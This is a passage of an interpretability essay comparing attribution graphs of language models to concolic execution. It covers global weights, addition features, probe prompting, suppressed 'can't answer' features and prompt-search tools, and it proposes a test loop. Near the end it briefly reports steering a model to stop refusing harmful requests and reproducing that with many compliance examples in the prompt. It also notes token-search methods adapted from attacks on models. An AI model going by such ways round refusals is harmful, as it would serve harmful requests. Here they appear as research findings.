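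The definition would also be too loose if sharing most heads and MLP layers were enough, because even unrelated tasks could then count as following the same path. A circuit merged from addition and entity binding would seem to show that both tasks use one mechanism. To rule this out, a researcher also needs prompts on which the explanation should fail. For "Aunt Sally", one could replace both titles with "Uncle" and expect the head to keep attending to the name, then replace only the last title and expect that attention to fall. If the head behaved the same way in both cases, matching titles would not be what controls its attention.

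## Averages and contrasting prompts: extending a graph beyond one input

An attribution graph and a path condition both start from a single run. A concolic tool then negates a condition to find an input that takes another path, and some tools also combine several paths into one description. Researchers have tried rough equivalents of both with language models by averaging the connections between features over many prompts and by comparing prompts that differ in one chosen respect.

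### Merging paths and summarizing functions

Baldoni and colleagues explain *state merging* with a function that doubles y if x is below 5 and triples it otherwise. Exploring the function path by path produces two formulas. A tool that merges the paths before the function returns keeps only one:

result = 2y if x < 5, otherwise 3y

The merged path condition is "x < 5 or x ≥ 5", which is always true, so the formula covers every input. The formula is also exact because it still contains the test that separates the two cases. A tool doesn't have to merge everything. *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (2023) describes a procedure in which the tool explores a loop or function, sorts the results into compatible groups, and merges each group separately.

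A *function summary* stores such a result for reuse. For a function that returns the absolute value of x, the summary would be

(x ≥ 0 and result = x) or (x < 0 and result = −x)

The tool explores the function once and inserts this formula wherever the program calls the function again. Both techniques reduce the number of paths but make the formulas harder to solve, since each "or" gives the solver another choice to consider.

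Averaging differs from merging because it drops the conditions that separate the branches. If half of all inputs take each branch of the doubling function, the average of the two formulas is 2.5y, which is wrong for every input except y = 0. A description of many prompts has the same problem if it leaves out the conditions that distinguish them.

### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

The virtual weight between two features in an attribution graph depends partly on the prompt, because some routes between them pass through attention heads. The route that stays at one token position does not. Ameisen and colleagues calculate its weight from the transcoder alone:

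V(s→t) = Σₖ d(s,k)ᵀ · eₜ

As before, d(s,k) is what feature s writes into layer k, and eₜ is the encoder vector of feature t. Ameisen and colleagues call such prompt-independent quantities *global weights*.

Ge and colleagues see this constancy as a reason to expect explanations to carry over to other prompts. If an earlier feature was the main cause of a later one on one prompt, it should usually activate the later feature on another prompt too, unless new features with negative weights are also active. A graph of the original prompt doesn't show which features those would be.

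Global weights are hard to read because of *interference*. Millions of features share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so nearly every pair has some nonzero weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

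Their correction multiplies each weight by a measure of how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together:

corrected weight = V(s→t) · E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the two activations, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The result is the average edge from s to t along the direct route, with more weight on tokens where t is strongly active. After this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

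A small example shows what the correction removes. Suppose the target's activations on four tokens are 4, 2, 0 and 0.

| Source feature | V | Activations on the four tokens | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 1.17 |
| B | 0.8 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 0, 0, 0, 3 | 0 |

Feature B has a larger weight than A but never helps to activate the target, so weighting by co-activation is right to remove it. The weighting also removes feature C, which may be the reason the target is off on the fourth token. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting handles inhibition badly. The features it hides include those that could make Ge and colleagues' expectation fail on a new prompt.

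The corrected weights also omit everything that passes through attention. Ameisen and colleagues give this as one reason they found most global connections difficult to understand.

### From one sum to ten thousand

Addition was the main exception. The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku includes "add" features, which respond to one of the numbers; "lookup table" features, which respond to a combination, such as a 6 and a 9 in the last digits; and "sum" features, which respond to a property of the total, such as ending in 5.

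To see how far this pattern extends, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activation on a grid with one number along each side. The grid shows which of these sums activate the feature. A path condition gives this kind of information about inputs, but an ordinary attribution graph does not. For example, a feature that requires a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 would be active on exactly 100 of the 10,000 sums.

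They then kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the sums and examined the global weights between them. Most connections now had a clear meaning. For example, features for totals ending in 5 received input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and from those for 7 + 8. A graph of 36 + 59 alone would not show the connection from 7 + 8.

The lookup features are there because no feature can recognize a total directly from the two numbers. Until some feature combines them, each number makes its own separate contribution to a later feature's preactivation p, so

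p(1 + 4) + p(2 + 3) = p(1 + 3) + p(2 + 4)

If a feature is active on both sums on the left, which equal 5, at least one preactivation on the right must exceed the threshold, so the feature is also active on a total of 4 or 6. An intermediate step avoids this. The same argument applies to every sum, not just the one in the graph.

Because the domain was narrow, Ameisen and colleagues could test every input instead of guessing a feature's role from examples. They also removed most of the interference by dropping features that are rarely active on sums. The prompts share one template, so attention probably moves the two numbers in much the same way each time, although the global weights don't show this.

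Labels based on ordinary text were less reliable even for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a 6 + 9 lookup feature for one that detects any total ending in 5. They saw only from the grid that it was inactive on sums such as 7 + 8.

The addition graph is closer to a merged state than to an average, because each feature keeps its threshold and the thresholds determine which connections matter for a given sum. But the graph describes the transcoder's features, and it might not predict the model's answer to all 10,000 sums even though its connections are readable.

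### Twelve prompts with no feature in common

Prompts in ordinary language don't divide into such clear groups. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. Features from larger transcoders seemed even more specific.

Keeping only what the twelve graphs share would therefore remove every feature that promotes "during". A combined explanation, like a function summary, needs an "or" to express that one of several features is active and any of them promotes the word. Ameisen and colleagues get a similar effect by grouping features into supernodes by hand, but they note that this is slow and probably loses information.

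Birardi and Paulo automate the grouping with *probe prompting*. For a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five related prompts, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Fixed rules then group the features by the tokens on which they are most active across these prompts.

On the original prompt, one feature looked like a detector for the word "is". On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", and at all these positions "capital" was about to follow. Birardi and Paulo therefore labeled it as promoting "capital". For the Dallas prompt, the method sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

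Besides the swaps to Austin, they tried swapping answers between every pair of items in four subject areas. They also measured the overlap between the graphs for different items, which is the number of features in both graphs divided by the number in at least one.

| Subject | Successful swaps | Overlap, early layers | Overlap, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 72.8% | 0.54 | 0.29 |
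| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

These success rates use the best combination of groups and the best strength for each pair. With one fixed setting, only 31.4% of the swaps between state capitals worked. When Birardi and Paulo tuned random features too, only 0.7% of those swaps worked, so the tuning doesn't explain the whole effect.

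The overlaps suggest that the early part of a graph is more general than the late part. Two questions about state capitals share much of their template processing, while the features nearer the output are more specific to the answer. The swaps are consistent with this. Swapping the groups for the state and its capital worked on 43.6% of pairs at the fixed strength. Also swapping the groups for the city named in the prompt lowered this to 31.5%.

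Some late features may be more general than their labels. The method labeled the same 15 features as promoting "Austin" in the Dallas graph and "Sacramento" in the Oakland graph. But Birardi and Paulo warn that these two graphs were unusually similar, with more overlap than about 93% of pairs of states.

### Features that stayed off

A feature that stayed off is like a branch that a program didn't take. An ordinary attribution graph leaves out such features, including the "can't answer" features that Claude 3.5 Haiku suppresses when it recognizes a name.

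Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They looked at every feature that was active on at least one prompt in a pair. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin and inactive for Jordan, so the comparison revealed a branch that was missing from the Jordan graph. Co-activation weights would not have shown the connection between features for known names and "can't answer" features, because the two are rarely active together.

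This method requires someone to think of the contrasting prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a more automatic search for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 and two inputs, +5 and −4. Its preactivation is 1, so it is off, but removing the negative input would raise the preactivation to 5 and turn it on. Another feature, with the same threshold and a single input of +1.9, is closer to its threshold, but removing that input would not activate it. The search therefore finds features that negative inputs keep off, which are not necessarily the ones nearest their thresholds.

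With about 88 active features per token, ablating each feature in a ten-token prompt one at a time would take around 880 runs. The frozen graph could give a first estimate with less computation, because subtracting a negative edge from a feature's preactivation predicts the ablation's effect.

Such an ablation shows which condition might change and what would follow, but unlike a concolic tool's negation of a condition, it doesn't provide an input. The Batkin prompt is a real input, but changing the name may also change hundreds of other features, whereas a concolic tool would try to keep the earlier conditions fixed.

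### Why it is hard to solve for a prompt

A solver can set an integer to any value in its range, but it would have to build a prompt from tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts. The conditions on attention are also quadratic, and those on later layers are even more complicated.

Prompts form a countable set, while the possible activation vectors form a continuum, so many internal states correspond to no prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) start from this fact in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* and prove that adding a typical steering vector to the residual stream almost surely produces a state that no prompt could produce. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover models that store numbers at limited precision.

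They also tested three models with up to about a billion parameters. They used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that tries every token in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then moves to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from normal activations but failed at the first token every time with steered activations. Choosing the nearest token at each position mostly gave back the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

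This is a serious obstacle to finding a prompt that reproduces an ablation exactly. It matters less for flipping a condition, which only requires crossing a threshold. Any prompt that puts the feature's preactivation above 2 will work, and there may be many.

Several groups have built tools that search for such prompts. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) adapts a method for attacking language models to search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature. The method uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would help, runs the model on a sample of them, and keeps the best. It also rewards text to which the model assigns high probability, which favors readable prompts.

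These searches often get stuck, since replacing one token at a time can fail where only a coordinated change of several tokens would help. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested methods on 205 features and found it difficult to produce text that was fluent and also activated the feature strongly. In a related task, the goal was to make "rash" a more likely description of a healthcare plan. The search inserted a garbled phrase about shingles and fever, which met the objective by evoking the skin condition instead of the intended meaning, "reckless".

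Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found that the starting prompt strongly affects whether the search succeeds. Their method therefore develops several groups of prompts in parallel and prevents any group from displacing the others early on. A run for one feature in Gemma 2 2B takes about 80 seconds on one graphics processor. They have also extended the method to two features at once.

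A concolic query would be harder to answer, because the prompt would also have to keep many other features on or off. A solver can sometimes prove that no input satisfies a formula, but when one of these searches finds nothing, a suitable prompt may still exist.

### A concolic loop for attribution graphs

These tools could be combined into a loop like the concolic one. The following procedure is a proposal, and it appears to be untested:

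1. Build the graph for one prompt. Record the preactivation and threshold of each influential feature and of each inactive feature that is one ablation away. For each important attention head, record which position won and by how much.
2. Choose one condition to flip, starting with those that the graph predicts will most affect the output.
3. Before looking for a prompt, write down the prediction: which later features should change, which should not, and what the model should answer.
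4. Search for a prompt that flips the condition and keeps as many of the others as possible. A language model could suggest small edits, and a token search could refine them.
5. Run the original model on the new prompt and build a second graph. Compare both the answer and the recorded conditions with the prediction.
6. If other conditions changed too, record a divergence and look for a closer prompt. If the prediction was right, keep both graphs, together with the condition that separates them.

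For the question about Michael Jordan, the condition would be that the "can't answer" features are below their thresholds. Replacing "Jordan" with "Batkin" should turn them on and make the model decline to answer. Using another famous athlete's name should leave them off. An invented "Peter Jordan" would be a harder test, because it would show whether the surname alone is enough to keep them off. Birardi and Paulo recommend such near-misses for future probe prompts, since they should distinguish better between similar concepts.

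Step 5 compares the graphs as well as the answers because a model can reach the same answer in different ways. Mishra and colleagues steered a model to stop refusing harmful requests, then got a similar result by filling the prompt with examples of compliance. As they added examples, the model's activations moved farther from the steered ones. Someone who checked only the answers would have concluded that the prompt had the same effect as the steering.

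The procedure also needs a control, because a random change to a prompt can change the model's answer. A researcher should make random edits of the same size and record how often the predicted changes occur anyway. The conditions are informative only if they predict the model's behavior better than this baseline, and better than assuming that the original answer will stay the same.
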